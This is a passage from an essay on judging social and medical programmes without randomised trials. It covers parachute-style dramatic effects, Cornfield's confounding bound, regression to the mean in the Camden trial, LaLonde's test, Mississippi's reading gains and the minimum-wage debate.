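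Past accuracy is also weak evidence of how accurate predictions will be for programmes unlike those in the test. Only two of Vivalt's 39 papers examined policies without random assignment, one on banning phones in schools and the other on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Two papers are too few to show how well the models predict the effects of a new law. A model would have even less evidence to draw on for a national job guarantee, because nobody has run trials of one.

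## When is observation without a control group enough?

An official who distrusts forecasts could start the programme and watch what happens to the people in it. With job coaching, some of them would have found work anyway, so observation alone can't show whether the coaching helped. Observation is enough when people already know what would have happened without the programme. For example, people don't need a control group to believe that firefighters put out fires. Researchers have tried to work out how to recognise such cases.

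### The parachute argument

In 2003 the medical journal BMJ published a spoof by Smith and Pell, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that a few people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and suggested that the apparent benefit of parachutes might be selection bias, because people who jump without one probably have more psychiatric problems than people who wear one. They invited the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for a placebo-controlled trial.

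Parachutes do not need a controlled trial because the outcome without one is already well known. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies within minutes, whatever their income or state of mind. With a parachute, about one jump in 100,000 is fatal. The effect is too large and too fast to be explained by other differences between the two groups, so researchers would learn nothing new from a control group.

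Smith and Pell did not think observation was generally reliable. Their example was hormone replacement therapy, which many women take around the menopause. Women who took it had less heart disease than women who did not, and doctors recommended it partly for that reason. Randomised trials then showed that it increased the risk of heart disease.

People are also poor at telling which treatments are like parachutes. By early 2016, 822 articles had cited the spoof, and 35 of them used it to argue that researchers could not ethically or practically test some medical practice. Researchers had already tested or started to test 22 of those 35 practices. Six had a clear benefit, five had no benefit or did harm, and five had mixed results. Researchers had halted the trials of two more and were still testing the other four. The size of the benefit is known for five of the six practices that worked,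 and doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit.

These numbers may understate how often parachute claims are right, because researchers are more likely to run a trial when they have doubts. The 13 untested practices include putting patients with acute lung injury on a ventilator, which few doctors would want to withhold. Still, only six of the 16 practices with results clearly did what their supporters thought was too obvious to test.

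### A threshold for dramatic effects

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, proposed a rule for recognising real parachutes. They treat the effect as a signal and the normal course of the condition as background noise, and compare the two:

rate ratio = rate of improvement with treatment ÷ rate of improvement without it

Glasziou and colleagues give the example of a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead pops out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had not moved in 720 earlier ten-second periods. Counting half a success for those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of success rates of 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440. A single success could mislead because people rarely write up their failures, but the technique also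 worked for 15 of the 19 children in a published series. Glasziou and colleagues think that is enough to recommend it without a trial.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect without randomisation if the rates of the outcome with and without treatment differ by a ratio above 10, and the result would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. They admit that the cut-off of 10 is a matter of judgement. Hormone replacement therapy falls well short of it, since the women who took it appeared to have about half the risk of heart disease, a ratio of 2. The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine also falls short as a treatment for COVID-19. Several non-randomised studies suggested that it cut illness and death by half or more, but large trials then found no benefit, as Straight Talk on Evidence recounts.

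It does not take many patients to show a dramatic effect. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* reports on dostarlimab, a cancer drug given to people with a particular type of rectal tumour. The tumour disappeared in all of the first 12 patients, without surgery or radiotherapy. Even if one such tumour in ten went away by itself, which is far more than any doctor would expect, the chance of all 12 doing so would be one in a trillion. These 12 cases cannot show whether the patients will live longer than people who have the usual surgery.

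### Cornfield's rule

The reason a large ratio is reassuring comes from the 1950s debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times as much lung cancer as non-smokers, but nobody could randomly assign people to smoke. Sceptics suggested that a hidden factor, such as an inherited trait, made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues asked how strong that factor would have to be to explain the difference.

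Suppose that smoking is harmless and a hidden trait causes every case of lung cancer. Smokers will then have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers only if the trait is nine times as common among them. If some people without the trait also get cancer, the trait must be more than nine times as common, because those people have the same risk in both groups, which pulls the ratio of cancer rates towards 1. So a hidden trait must be at least as unevenly spread between the groups as the effect it is supposed to explain. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. Zwahlen (2009) recounts, in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, Cornfield and his colleagues' argument that nobody could name a trait that came close to that ratio.

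Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, made the rule stricter. Say that a hidden factor is at most *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk by at most *b*. The largest ratio it can produce is:

(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

A factor that is twice as common among smokers and doubles the risk of cancer can produce a risk ratio of at most 1.33. To explain away an observed ratio R, a factor must be at least R times as common among smokers and must multiply the risk of cancer by at least R. The larger of those two numbers must also be at least R + √(R × (R − 1)).

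| Comparison | Observed ratio | Minimum for both *a* and *b* | Minimum for the larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching volunteers and non-volunteers in work | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.2 |
| Heart disease without and with hormone therapy | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Lung cancer in smokers and non-smokers | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |
| Glasziou and colleagues' cut-off | 10 | 10 | 19.5 |

The first row compares the 50 per cent of coaching volunteers who found work with the 35 per cent of non-volunteers who did. Motivation could easily explain the whole gap. Suppose that, with or without coaching, 60 per cent of keen people find work and 20 per cent of other people do. If 75 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the non-volunteers are keen, their employment rates will be 50 and 35 per cent even though coaching has no effect.

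Cornfield's rule deals only with hidden differences between groups. A large ratio can also come from bad measurement, or from a clinic that reports only its successes.

### Why social programmes rarely pass

A few social programmes have parachute-like effects on their most immediate outcome. Suppose a charity gives a flat to a man who has slept on the street for three years, and he sleeps indoors that week. Glasziou and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/156), or 312, and the charity doesn't need a control group to show that the flat is why he is indoors. But the charity may also hope that the flat will help him stop drinking and find work. Those changes take months, have many other causes and sometimes happen without any help.

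Most social programmes aim at outcomes of this slower kind, and their effects are far too small to detect without a control group. If coaching raises employment from 45 to 50 per cent, the ratio is 1.1. Even the 43 per cent fall in violence from the Chicago summer jobs programme gives a ratio of only about 1.8.

People also tend to enter programmes when their lives are going unusually badly. For example, trainees' earnings fall just before they start a course, a pattern economists call the "Ashenfelter dip" after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. They often sign up because they have lost a job or some shifts. A warehouse worker who normally earns $20,000 a year might earn $12,000 in the year he is laid off, take a course and then earn $19,000. He then earns $7,000 more than in the year before the course and $1,000 less than in a normal year, but neither figure is the effect of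 the course.

The dip is a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a measure varies equally in two periods and has a correlation of r between them, then on average:

later value = mean + r × (earlier value − mean)

Suppose patients of a clinic average one hospital stay a year, with a correlation of 0.4 from one year to the next. Those who had five stays this year will average about 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 next year, a fall of almost half, even if nobody intervenes.

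### The Camden trial

In Camden, New Jersey, a group of health organisations called the Camden Coalition tried to help the heaviest users of the city's hospitals. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients at home after they left hospital, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The patients who qualified were less than 0.5 per cent of the population but accounted for 11 per cent of hospital spending. The scheme became nationally famous, and federal money helped other cities copy it. The early evidence included a before-and-after comparison of health spending for just 36 patients.

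The Coalition then agreed to a trial, reported in *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to ordinary care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of the programme group had been readmitted, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 8, so a modest benefit remains possible.

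In Camden, hospital admissions fell about as much in the control group as in the programme group. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked very successful, because the share of its patients with a hospital stay was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after it began than in the six months before. Patients could join only if they had been in hospital during those earlier six months, so the share started at 100 per cent and could only fall. Patients also tend to enter such schemes when their illnesses flare up, as J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* explains, and many then go back to using less hospital care without help.

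The choice of starting period even changed the direction of the result. The share of patients with a hospital stay had risen by 29 percentage points compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before the programme. An opponent could have used the same patients' records to claim that the home visits were putting people in hospital.

Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), some of whom work for the Coalition, later reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They found fewer readmissions within 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more fully. That may be a real benefit for some people, but their significant results do not include the trial's main outcome, the share of patients readmitted within 180 days.

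### LaLonde's test

An evaluator without a trial can try to improve on a before-and-after comparison by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested how well this worked, using the National Supported Work Demonstration, the 1970s trial of structured paid jobs. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, applied the statistical methods economists then used, and compared the results with those of the trial.

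*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews LaLonde's findings. In the trial data, the programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women, and all seven of LaLonde's regression models gave similar figures. When the survey groups replaced the trial's control group, the same models often showed large losses. Their estimates also varied widely, and checking how well each model fitted the data was little help in choosing the right one.

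The survey groups were too different from the trial group. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the programme, while men in the two main survey groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde also ran what economists now call a placebo test, which checks for an effect where none is possible. Training that began after 1975 cannot have changed earnings in 1975, so if a method produces an estimated effect on 1975 earnings, it has failed to adjust for some difference between the groups.

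In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of the men for whom earlier earnings records existed, and kept only the survey members who resembled them. Their estimates came close to the trial's figure of $1,794 for that subset. Imbens and Xu have since tried a range of modern methods on the same data. The methods mostly agree once the groups are similar, but the placebo tests generally still fail. An analyst without the trial would therefore have had good reason to distrust the estimates, even though they were about right.

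Imbens and Xu conclude that non-randomised methods sometimes reproduce a trial's result, and that researchers are now better at judging when this is likely. If several methods share a bias, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A placebo test is more useful because it can expose a difference between the groups that nobody has measured.

### Mississippi's reading scores

The same problems arise in a current argument about schools. In 2013 Mississippi, one of the poorest American states, passed a law to improve early reading. The state sent coaches into schools and trained teachers in phonics, which teaches children to link letters with sounds. It also introduced a "third-grade gate", which makes children repeat the year if they fail a reading test at about age nine.

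Mississippi's reading scores are themselves impressive. The main evidence is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in every state. From 2013 to 2019, Mississippi's average fourth-grade reading score rose more than any other state's, according to ASCD's *New findings on 3rd grade retention for struggling readers*. The online magazine The Argument reports that the share of its fourth-graders at the top level has risen from 3 to 7 per cent since 2013. *Maybe Mississippi's reading 'miracle' isn't miraculous* notes that the state's white, Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils each outscored the same group nationally, so its position does not depend on having more pupils from higher-scoring groups.

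The disagreement is mostly about the cause. NEPC (2026), an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, accepts that Mississippi's scores improved but questions how much of the improvement was due to the reforms. Luck probably contributed, because commentators picked out Mississippi for having the largest gain, and the largest of 50 gains is likely to include some luck.

The most disputed explanation for the gain is the gate, which keeps the weakest readers in third grade. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, attribute nearly all of the gain to holding children back, and recall David Hume's warning that the evidence for a miracle is rarely good enough. Children who are held back do not take the fourth-grade test that year. News From The States puts their share at around 6 per cent in recent years.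 If scores follow a bell curve, removing the bottom 6 per cent raises the average by about 0.13 SD, twice the effect of the average school programme in the complete trial records.

The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* replied that the article was full of factual errors. For instance, Wainer and colleagues had ranked Mississippi last in the country for fourth-grade mathematics in 2024. According to *Childhood and education 17 is our children reading*, it ranked 16th, and first after adjustment for pupils' backgrounds. Robinson confirmed the mistake and agreed to remove the claim. The error was careless, but correcting it does not refute the argument about reading.

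A better objection is that the children who repeat a year still reach fourth grade twelve months later, joining a class whose own weakest readers have been held back. After the first year, the pupils taking the test are therefore about as varied as before, except that some are a year older and have had an extra year of teaching.

Repeating third grade may help these children a good deal. ASCD describes a study of Mississippi children who scored close to the pass mark in 2015. By sixth grade, those who had repeated third grade were on average at the 62nd percentile in English, and those who had narrowly moved up were at the 20th. This comparison is fairer than most, because children just above and just below a pass mark should be alike. Brookings' *Is retaining students in the early grades self defeating* reports that similar studies in Florida also found gains lasting several years. But the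 Mississippi gap is more than 1.1 SD, about five times what pupils that age normally gain in reading in a year, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Even a gain of that size for 6 per cent of pupils would raise the state's average by only about 0.07 SD.

Holding children back is an even weaker explanation for the rise in the share of pupils at the top level. Removing 6 per cent of pupils, all of them poor readers, would increase that share from 3 to 3.2 per cent. One reader of The Argument wondered whether the rest could be explained by the repeaters being older. If as many as one in ten repeaters reached the top level, they would add 0.6 points, but the actual increase was 4 points.

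The retention rule could still have mattered by frightening schools and parents into helping children before they failed. In *Grade 8 NAEP* (2026), the education writer Paul Thomas cites multi-state research that found reading reforms raised scores only where schools also held children back. If the threat is what raises scores, a state that adopts the phonics without the retention rule may see smaller gains than it expects.

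Several comparisons could help to separate these explanations:

- **Scores before the gate.** The law delayed the gate for two years, so it cannot have removed or aged any of the pupils tested in that time. A rise in those years would have to come from something else, such as the coaching or the threat.
- **Children born in the same year.** Comparing by age instead of by school grade would remove the advantage that repeaters get from being older.
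- **States with only part of the package.** Some states have coaches and no gate, or a gate and little coaching. News From The States claims that Alabama was ahead of Mississippi until it lost the money for its coaches, but this is one more uncontrolled observation.
- **Mathematics.** This is a rough placebo test. Skeptic's *The Mississippi Miracle* reports that, after adjustment for poverty, Mississippi has moved to the top in fourth-grade mathematics as well as reading. The study of repeaters found no effect on mathematics, and phonics lessons would not obviously improve it, so something broader may have changed in the state's schools.
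- **Later grades.** Thomas argues that eighth-grade scores are a better measure and that the early gains vanish by then. The first children to face the gate could not reach eighth grade until 2020, so only results since then are relevant. Gains that fade may also have been real while they lasted.
- **Other tests.** Von Hippel and Hogan (2026), in *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle*, the latest contribution, look beyond NAEP and defend the gains.

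On the present evidence, Mississippi's children probably read better than they would have without the reforms, but nobody has shown which part of the package was responsible. Yglesias thinks a governor whose state's scores are falling should adopt some of Mississippi's reforms anyway.

### A checklist for plain observation

An official looking at a programme's results without a control group can ask:

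1. Was the problem stable or getting steadily worse before the programme began? Unemployment and illness often improve without help.
2. Did the change come quickly, compared with how long the problem had lasted?
3. Is the rate of improvement more than ten times what it was before, or what similar people experience? At a ratio of 2, a fairly ordinary hidden difference could explain the result.
4. Did people join at a low point, or have to be doing badly to qualify? If so, compare their results with several earlier periods and see whether the answer changes.
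5. Do the figures include everyone who started, including those who dropped out?
6. Are the people measured afterwards the same sort of people as those measured before, and of the same age?
7. Did anything else change at the same time?
8. Did outcomes that the programme could not have affected stay the same?

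## When is a theory or a known mechanism enough?

Employment rises and falls for many reasons, so nobody can tell whether a higher minimum wage has reduced it just by watching what happens afterwards. Economists long thought they knew the answer because textbook theory implies that employers buy less labour when it costs more. Since the early 1990s, many studies have found small job losses or none, and economists still disagree about whether to believe the theory or the studies.

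### Caplan's case for the theory

In an essay on Bet On It, Caplan sides with the theory. Before seeing any evidence, he is more than 99 per cent sure that a randomly chosen demand curve slopes down, that is, people buy less of something when its price rises. He bases this on every purchase he has made or considered, and on what others have told him about theirs. Don Boudreaux, another economist, defends such priors in *Yes Indeed* (2015). He argues that a biologist who has never studied trout can still be confident that natural selection shaped a trout's fin, and he thinks economists may be just as confident about the price of labour.

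Caplan also thinks that even the best social science is weak evidence. He expects a true theory to predict the data two-thirds of the time and a false theory to do so one-third of the time. If he starts out 99 per cent confident in a theory, then by Bayes' rule a study that contradicts it halves the odds in its favour from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1, and his confidence falls only to 98 per cent. It would take seven contrary studies with unrelated errors to bring him below 50 per cent. If the studies share flaws, as Caplan thinks they often do, seven might not be enough.

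Addressing readers who trust studies more than he does, Caplan argues that much of the relevant evidence comes from research on other subjects. He uses "myopic empiricism" for the belief that someone can become an expert on a question by reading only the leading studies that address it directly. He says four other bodies of research support the textbook view of the minimum wage.

Research on immigration mostly finds that low-skilled immigration has little effect on the wages of low-skilled natives. Caplan infers that employers' demand for labour is very sensitive to wages, so that a slightly lower wage leads them to hire all the newcomers. If so, a slightly higher wage should make them cut many jobs. But immigrants also spend money, which creates jobs, so wages might hold up even if demand for labour were not very sensitive to them.

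Caplan's second example is Europe, where most specialists blame strict labour rules for high long-term unemployment, though he concedes that minimum wages are only one of those rules. His third is price controls on housing, farm goods and energy, which tend to have the effects that textbooks predict. His last is Keynesian economics, which holds that recessions cause unemployment because wages do not fall. Caplan challenges Keynesians to explain why a law that holds wages up would be different. One difference is that customers spend less in a recession, but a government can raise the minimum wage when spending is steady.

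These comparisons are a fair reason to expect some job losses, but they are little help in estimating how many. Some generalisations are safer than others. Fast-food restaurants in two American states have far more in common than a restaurant and an oil well, so Caplan goes too far when he argues that anyone who refuses to generalise from housing to labour should also refuse to generalise from New Jersey in the 1990s to anywhere else.

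### Employers with power over wages

Caplan's 99 per cent is about demand curves. To conclude that a minimum wage costs jobs, he also has to assume that employers can hire as many people as they want at the going wage. Readers pointed this out when he first published the essay on Econlib in 2013. David Card and Alan Krueger, whose famous study Caplan admires, do not deny that demand curves slope down, but they think an employer often has to raise pay to attract more workers.

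Suppose a restaurant employs ten cooks at $12 an hour and would have to offer $12.50 to attract an eleventh. If it pays all its cooks the same, the eleventh costs $12.50 plus an extra 50 cents for each of the other ten, or $17.50 an hour. The eleventh cook would bring in only $16, so the restaurant doesn't hire one. Now suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $13. The restaurant has to pay the first ten cooks $13 anyway, so the eleventh costs only $13 and is worth hiring. If the minimum were $18, the restaurant wouldn't hire the eleventh cook, and it would also let the tenth go if that cook brought in $17.

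Economists call this employer market power, or monopsony. In the example, labour demand slopes down throughout, yet a moderate minimum wage creates a job and a high one destroys jobs. The theory Caplan relies on therefore predicts the direction of the effect on employment only if employers have little of this power.

This extra assumption affects how confident anyone should be. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure about demand curves but only 70 per cent sure that low-wage employers lack market power. If they see a 50 per cent chance of job losses when employers do have market power, they should be about 84 per cent sure that a minimum wage costs jobs. Three contrary studies with unrelated errors, each as weak as Caplan thinks studies are, would reduce that to 40 per cent but would leave Caplan 93 per cent sure.

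Noah Smith objects more broadly to trusting one's sense of how markets work. In *Anti-empiricism is not humility* (2017), he argues that casual intuition mixes half-remembered theory and facts, received wisdom, anecdotes and political ideology. In his view, it is therefore a worse version of the theory and evidence people could use directly, with motivated reasoning added. Smith was answering the economist Russ Roberts, who had questioned how much statistical studies can establish, and only part of the criticism applies to Caplan. Caplan states his theory clearly, cites research, and points out that he believes in downward-sloping demand even where it is inconvenient for his politics, as with illegal drugs. But his 99 per cent comes from personal experience, mainly of people buying things, which is a weak guide to how restaurants set pay.

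Smith also notes that formal theory gives more than one answer. A model in which workers and employers take time to find each other can predict little immediate effect from a higher minimum wage. Economists need evidence to choose between models.

### From New Jersey to California

New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. Card and Krueger (1993), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise. Employment in the New Jersey restaurants grew by 13 per cent relative to those in Pennsylvania. In New Jersey restaurants that already paid more than the new minimum, employment grew no faster than in the Pennsylvania ones, which suggests that a stronger local economy did not cause the gain.

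Later studies cast doubt on the 13 per cent gain in jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records from 230 restaurants instead of telephone interviews. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payroll data, which suggests that many of the telephone answers were inaccurate. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, then analysed a combined set of payroll records and found no difference between the states in the growth of hours worked. The combined records showed neither the surprising gain in jobs nor the losses that the textbook theory predicts.

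Researchers have since studied hundreds of other increases. Their results are hard to compare, because the same legal minimum may affect half the workers in one group and hardly any in another. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, therefore divide the change in a group's employment by the change in its average pay:

own-wage elasticity = percentage change in employment ÷ percentage change in average wage

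Across 72 published studies, the median estimate is that when a minimum wage raises a group's average pay by 10 per cent, the group's employment falls by about 1.3 per cent, an elasticity of −0.13. The mean elasticity is −0.25. In the 21 studies that cover low-wage workers broadly, instead of a narrow group such as teenagers, the median is 0.02.

A median of published studies can still be wrong if many of them share a bias. Dube and Zipperer also include only studies that found a clear rise in wages. The rule is sensible because a minimum wage that did not raise pay could hardly have reduced employment, but it excludes a well-known 2016 study that did not report wages and implies very large job losses.

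Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, challenge one of the most influential studies to find no job loss from minimum-wage increases. That study compared states before and after 138 increases between 1979 and 2016, using states without an increase of their own as controls. It measured employment as a share of each state's current population. If a state loses 2 per cent of its jobs and 2 per cent of its people, the share stays the same, so this measure misses the lost jobs. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant and counted jobs at every wage level, total employment fell by about 0.6 per cent, or by 1.3 per cent if small states counted as much as large ones.

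Holding population constant creates a different problem. If people were leaving some states because of housing costs or the weather, this method would wrongly attribute the resulting job losses to the minimum wage. In the estimate that counts all states equally, nearly two-thirds of the lost jobs paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest that some firms closed, which would eliminate better-paid jobs too, but a state that was growing slowly for other reasons would show the same pattern. Their results for restaurants are harder to dismiss, because restaurant employment fell by about 1 per cent even as a share of current population, and by up to 2 per cent on other measures.

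Krueger warned in 2015 that a national minimum wage of $15 would put the country in "uncharted waters", according to Econlib. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) examined fast-food restaurants in places that moved to $15 over seven years. Pay rose substantially and employment did not fall, even in lower-wage counties.

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. According to Fortune (2026), Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found that weekly pay rose by 11 per cent and employment did not fall. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that fast-food employment was about 3.5 per cent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's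 $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that pay rose by about 7 per cent. His own-wage elasticity ranges from −0.29 to 0.26, depending on data and method, which implies anything from a 2 per cent fall in jobs to a rise of nearly 2 per cent.

It isn't clear which mechanism kept the losses small. Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs, which fits the employer market-power theory, because better pay makes it easier to keep staff. But workers would also hold on to better-paid jobs if other jobs had become scarce. Prices rose by about 1.5 per cent in Reich's study and by 3.3 to 3.6 per cent across all restaurants in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (2026), by Clemens and colleagues. The simplest version of the market-power theory predicts that prices should fall, because restaurants hire more people and sell more food. Customers therefore seem to have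 paid part of the cost, which could also have saved jobs.

### How many jobs is a higher wage worth?

Even the most pessimistic of these California estimates does not settle whether the policy was a mistake. If employment fell by 3.5 per cent and average pay rose by 7 per cent, the elasticity was −0.5, and fast-food workers as a group still earned about 3 per cent more. For small changes, the percentage change in total earnings is roughly the percentage rise in average pay multiplied by one plus the elasticity. The table applies this to 1,000 workers whose average pay rises by 10 per cent.

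| Own-wage elasticity | Change in jobs | Change in the group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +2 | +10.2% |
| −0.13 | −13 | +8.7% |
| −0.25 | −25 | +7.5% |
| −0.5 | −50 | +5% |
| −1 | −100 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −150 | −5% |

Every row except the first is consistent with the textbook theory, though a minister might welcome the outcome in the second row and reject the one in the last. The theory predicts the direction of the effect on jobs if employers have little market power, but the minister also needs to know its size. The median published estimate is slightly negative, so the theory may well be right about the direction. Caplan's further claim that job losses are "pronounced" has much less support.

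Some opponents of the minimum wage think it is enough to know that it reduces employment, whatever the size of the effect. In a discussion on Econlib (2015), a reader argued that a minimum wage could be worthwhile if a few people lost jobs and many others gained. Boudreaux answered that he mainly objects to a law that denies some low-skilled people work so that others can earn more, even if the group gains overall. No study can refute that value judgement, but most people who share his concern would still want to know whether the policy eliminates 13 jobs or 150.

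### New flats and nearby rents

Supply and demand has a better record of predicting the effect on nearby rents of new market-rate housing, which developers let or sell at whatever price they can get. The theory implies that more homes bring lower rents, other things being equal. Many residents expect the opposite on their own street, because they think a smart new block will attract richer people and expensive cafés, and nearby landlords will then raise their rents.

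Both effects are plausible, so theory alone cannot predict the net effect on rents in the surrounding streets. *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed, 2023) compared rents near new buildings with rents slightly further away and with rents near sites that developers built on later. The new buildings reduced nearby rents by about 6 per cent. *Do new housing units in your backyard raise your rents?* (Xiaodi Li, 2022) found that new high-rises in New York attracted restaurants, as residents feared, but that the extra supply had a larger effect on rents. A 10 per cent increase in the number of homes within 500 feet lowered rents by about 1 per cent.

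Other research has examined the mechanism itself. When well-off tenants move into a new building, their old homes become available to slightly poorer tenants, whose own homes then become available. Mast traced these moves through address records and estimated that a new building for 100 people eventually leads 45 to 70 people to leave neighbourhoods with below-average incomes, mostly within three years, which frees homes there for others.

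In Minneapolis, however, Anthony Damiano and Chris Frenier found in 2020 that new buildings lowered rents in expensive buildings nearby by about 3 per cent but raised them by nearly 7 per cent in the cheapest ones. None of these studies used random assignment, and developers may choose areas where rents are about to change. Comparisons between nearby and more distant streets also miss any fall in rents across the whole city. Still, researchers have measured the main counteracting effect, and it has usually been too small to reverse the predicted fall in rents. As with the minimum wage, researchers could not tell from supply and demand alone how big the change would be.

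### Face masks

A physically sound mechanism can also depend on uncertain behaviour. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, advised people with symptoms to wear masks, though critics accused health authorities of ignoring the obvious fact that a mask blocks droplets from the mouth and nose. Whitty doubted only that masks protected people who were not infected. But many infected people did not know they were infected, so the case for masking infected people was also a reason for healthy-looking people to cover their faces.

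How much a government can achieve by promoting masks depends on how many people wear them properly and whether wearers then take more risks, neither of which can be worked out from the physics. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2022), Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested a campaign of free masks and reminders in Bangladeshi villages. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. Most people still did not wear masks properly, so the trial measured the effect of the campaign, not the protection a mask gives someone who always wears it.

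### Do mechanisms count as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge of a mechanism should count as evidence alongside statistics. Jacob Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness*, calls the two sides "statisticalistas" and "mechanistas". Statisticalistas would judge whether something works only from trials and other studies of groups of people. Mechanistas say we also need evidence of how it works.

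Doctors can have good reason to use a treatment before anyone knows how it works. In James Lind's eighteenth-century trial, sailors with scurvy recovered when they ate citrus fruit, long before anyone knew about vitamins. Plausible mechanisms, on the other hand, have misled doctors badly. Some people who survive a heart attack later die from an irregular heartbeat, so doctors expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives. A trial in the 1980s found that more people died with the drugs than without them.

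Mechanistas answer that statistics can mislead too. In one randomised trial, a researcher arranged prayers for patients who had been in hospital several years earlier. The patients who were prayed for had slightly better results, even though those results came before the prayers. Almost nobody concludes that prayer can change the past, because the cause would have to come after its effect. Mechanistas also cite parachutes as a case where no trial is needed, because people understand how a parachute slows a fall.

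Stegenga uses Bayes' rule to show when each side is right. Knowledge of a mechanism can justify a very firm prior, as with parachutes or prayers meant to change the past. If the mechanism is only partly understood, good statistics should matter far more. Stegenga adds that statisticalistas must also consider mechanisms, because they need to know how plausible a treatment is before deciding how much a study should count.

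Caplan's low opinion of social science resembles the mechanistas' distrust of statistics. He treats the minimum wage rather like a parachute, as something whose effects can be judged from the mechanism without a trial. But employers may have market power, so economists do not understand the mechanism well enough to justify near-certainty.

Relying on mechanisms is especially difficult in social policy. Pérez-González (2023), in *Evidence of mechanisms in evidence-based policy*, argues that mechanisms can help show whether a correlation is causal, whether a programme will work elsewhere and what side effects it may have. For example, many studies link climate change to violent conflict, but there is limited evidence of how one leads to the other, which is a reason to doubt that the link is causal. Pérez-González also points out that researchers usually know only parts of a social mechanism,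 that unknown mechanisms may counteract the known ones, and that mechanisms are a poor guide to quantities. Social mechanisms also vary more from place to place than biological ones, since central banks and job markets differ between countries while nerve cells work in much the same way everywhere.

Pérez-González thinks hidden mechanisms are less of a problem when someone predicts a harmful side effect, because another mechanism would have to cancel the harm exactly. The minimum wage is a reason to be more cautious, because even a partial offset can make a warning of severe job losses wrong. Higher labour costs should destroy jobs, but easier recruitment and higher prices may have offset most of the losses.

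### Conditions for relying on a mechanism

To justify job coaching by its mechanism alone, the labour minister would need evidence that advice leads to applications, applications to interviews, and interviews to jobs. If each of these three steps is 80 per cent likely to work, independently of the others, the whole chain is only 51 per cent likely to work. Each extra step adds another chance of failure, even though a more detailed explanation may sound more convincing.

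The minister must also consider effects in the opposite direction, including stabilising forces that can return people to where they started. The minister can be sure the overall effect is positive only if the smallest plausible benefit is larger than the largest plausible offset. If participants might be taking anywhere from none to all of their new jobs from other unemployed people, the minister can't be sure that coaching will help the town as a whole.

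Finally, the minister needs to know the size of the effect at each step, because effects often shrink along the chain. Suppose coaching increases applications by 40 per cent, and the percentage increase halves at each later step. Interviews then rise by 20 per cent and job-finding by 10 per cent. If 45 per cent of participants would have found work without coaching, 49.5 per cent do with it. If a third of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other unemployed people, the town gains 3 jobs per 100 participants. Better evidence for the first step would not make this prediction reliable if the figures for the other steps were guesses.

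These conditions are strict because they are meant for a minister who wants to do without a trial. A mechanism that meets only some of them can still inform a prior or show where a programme is most likely to fail.

### Testing one link

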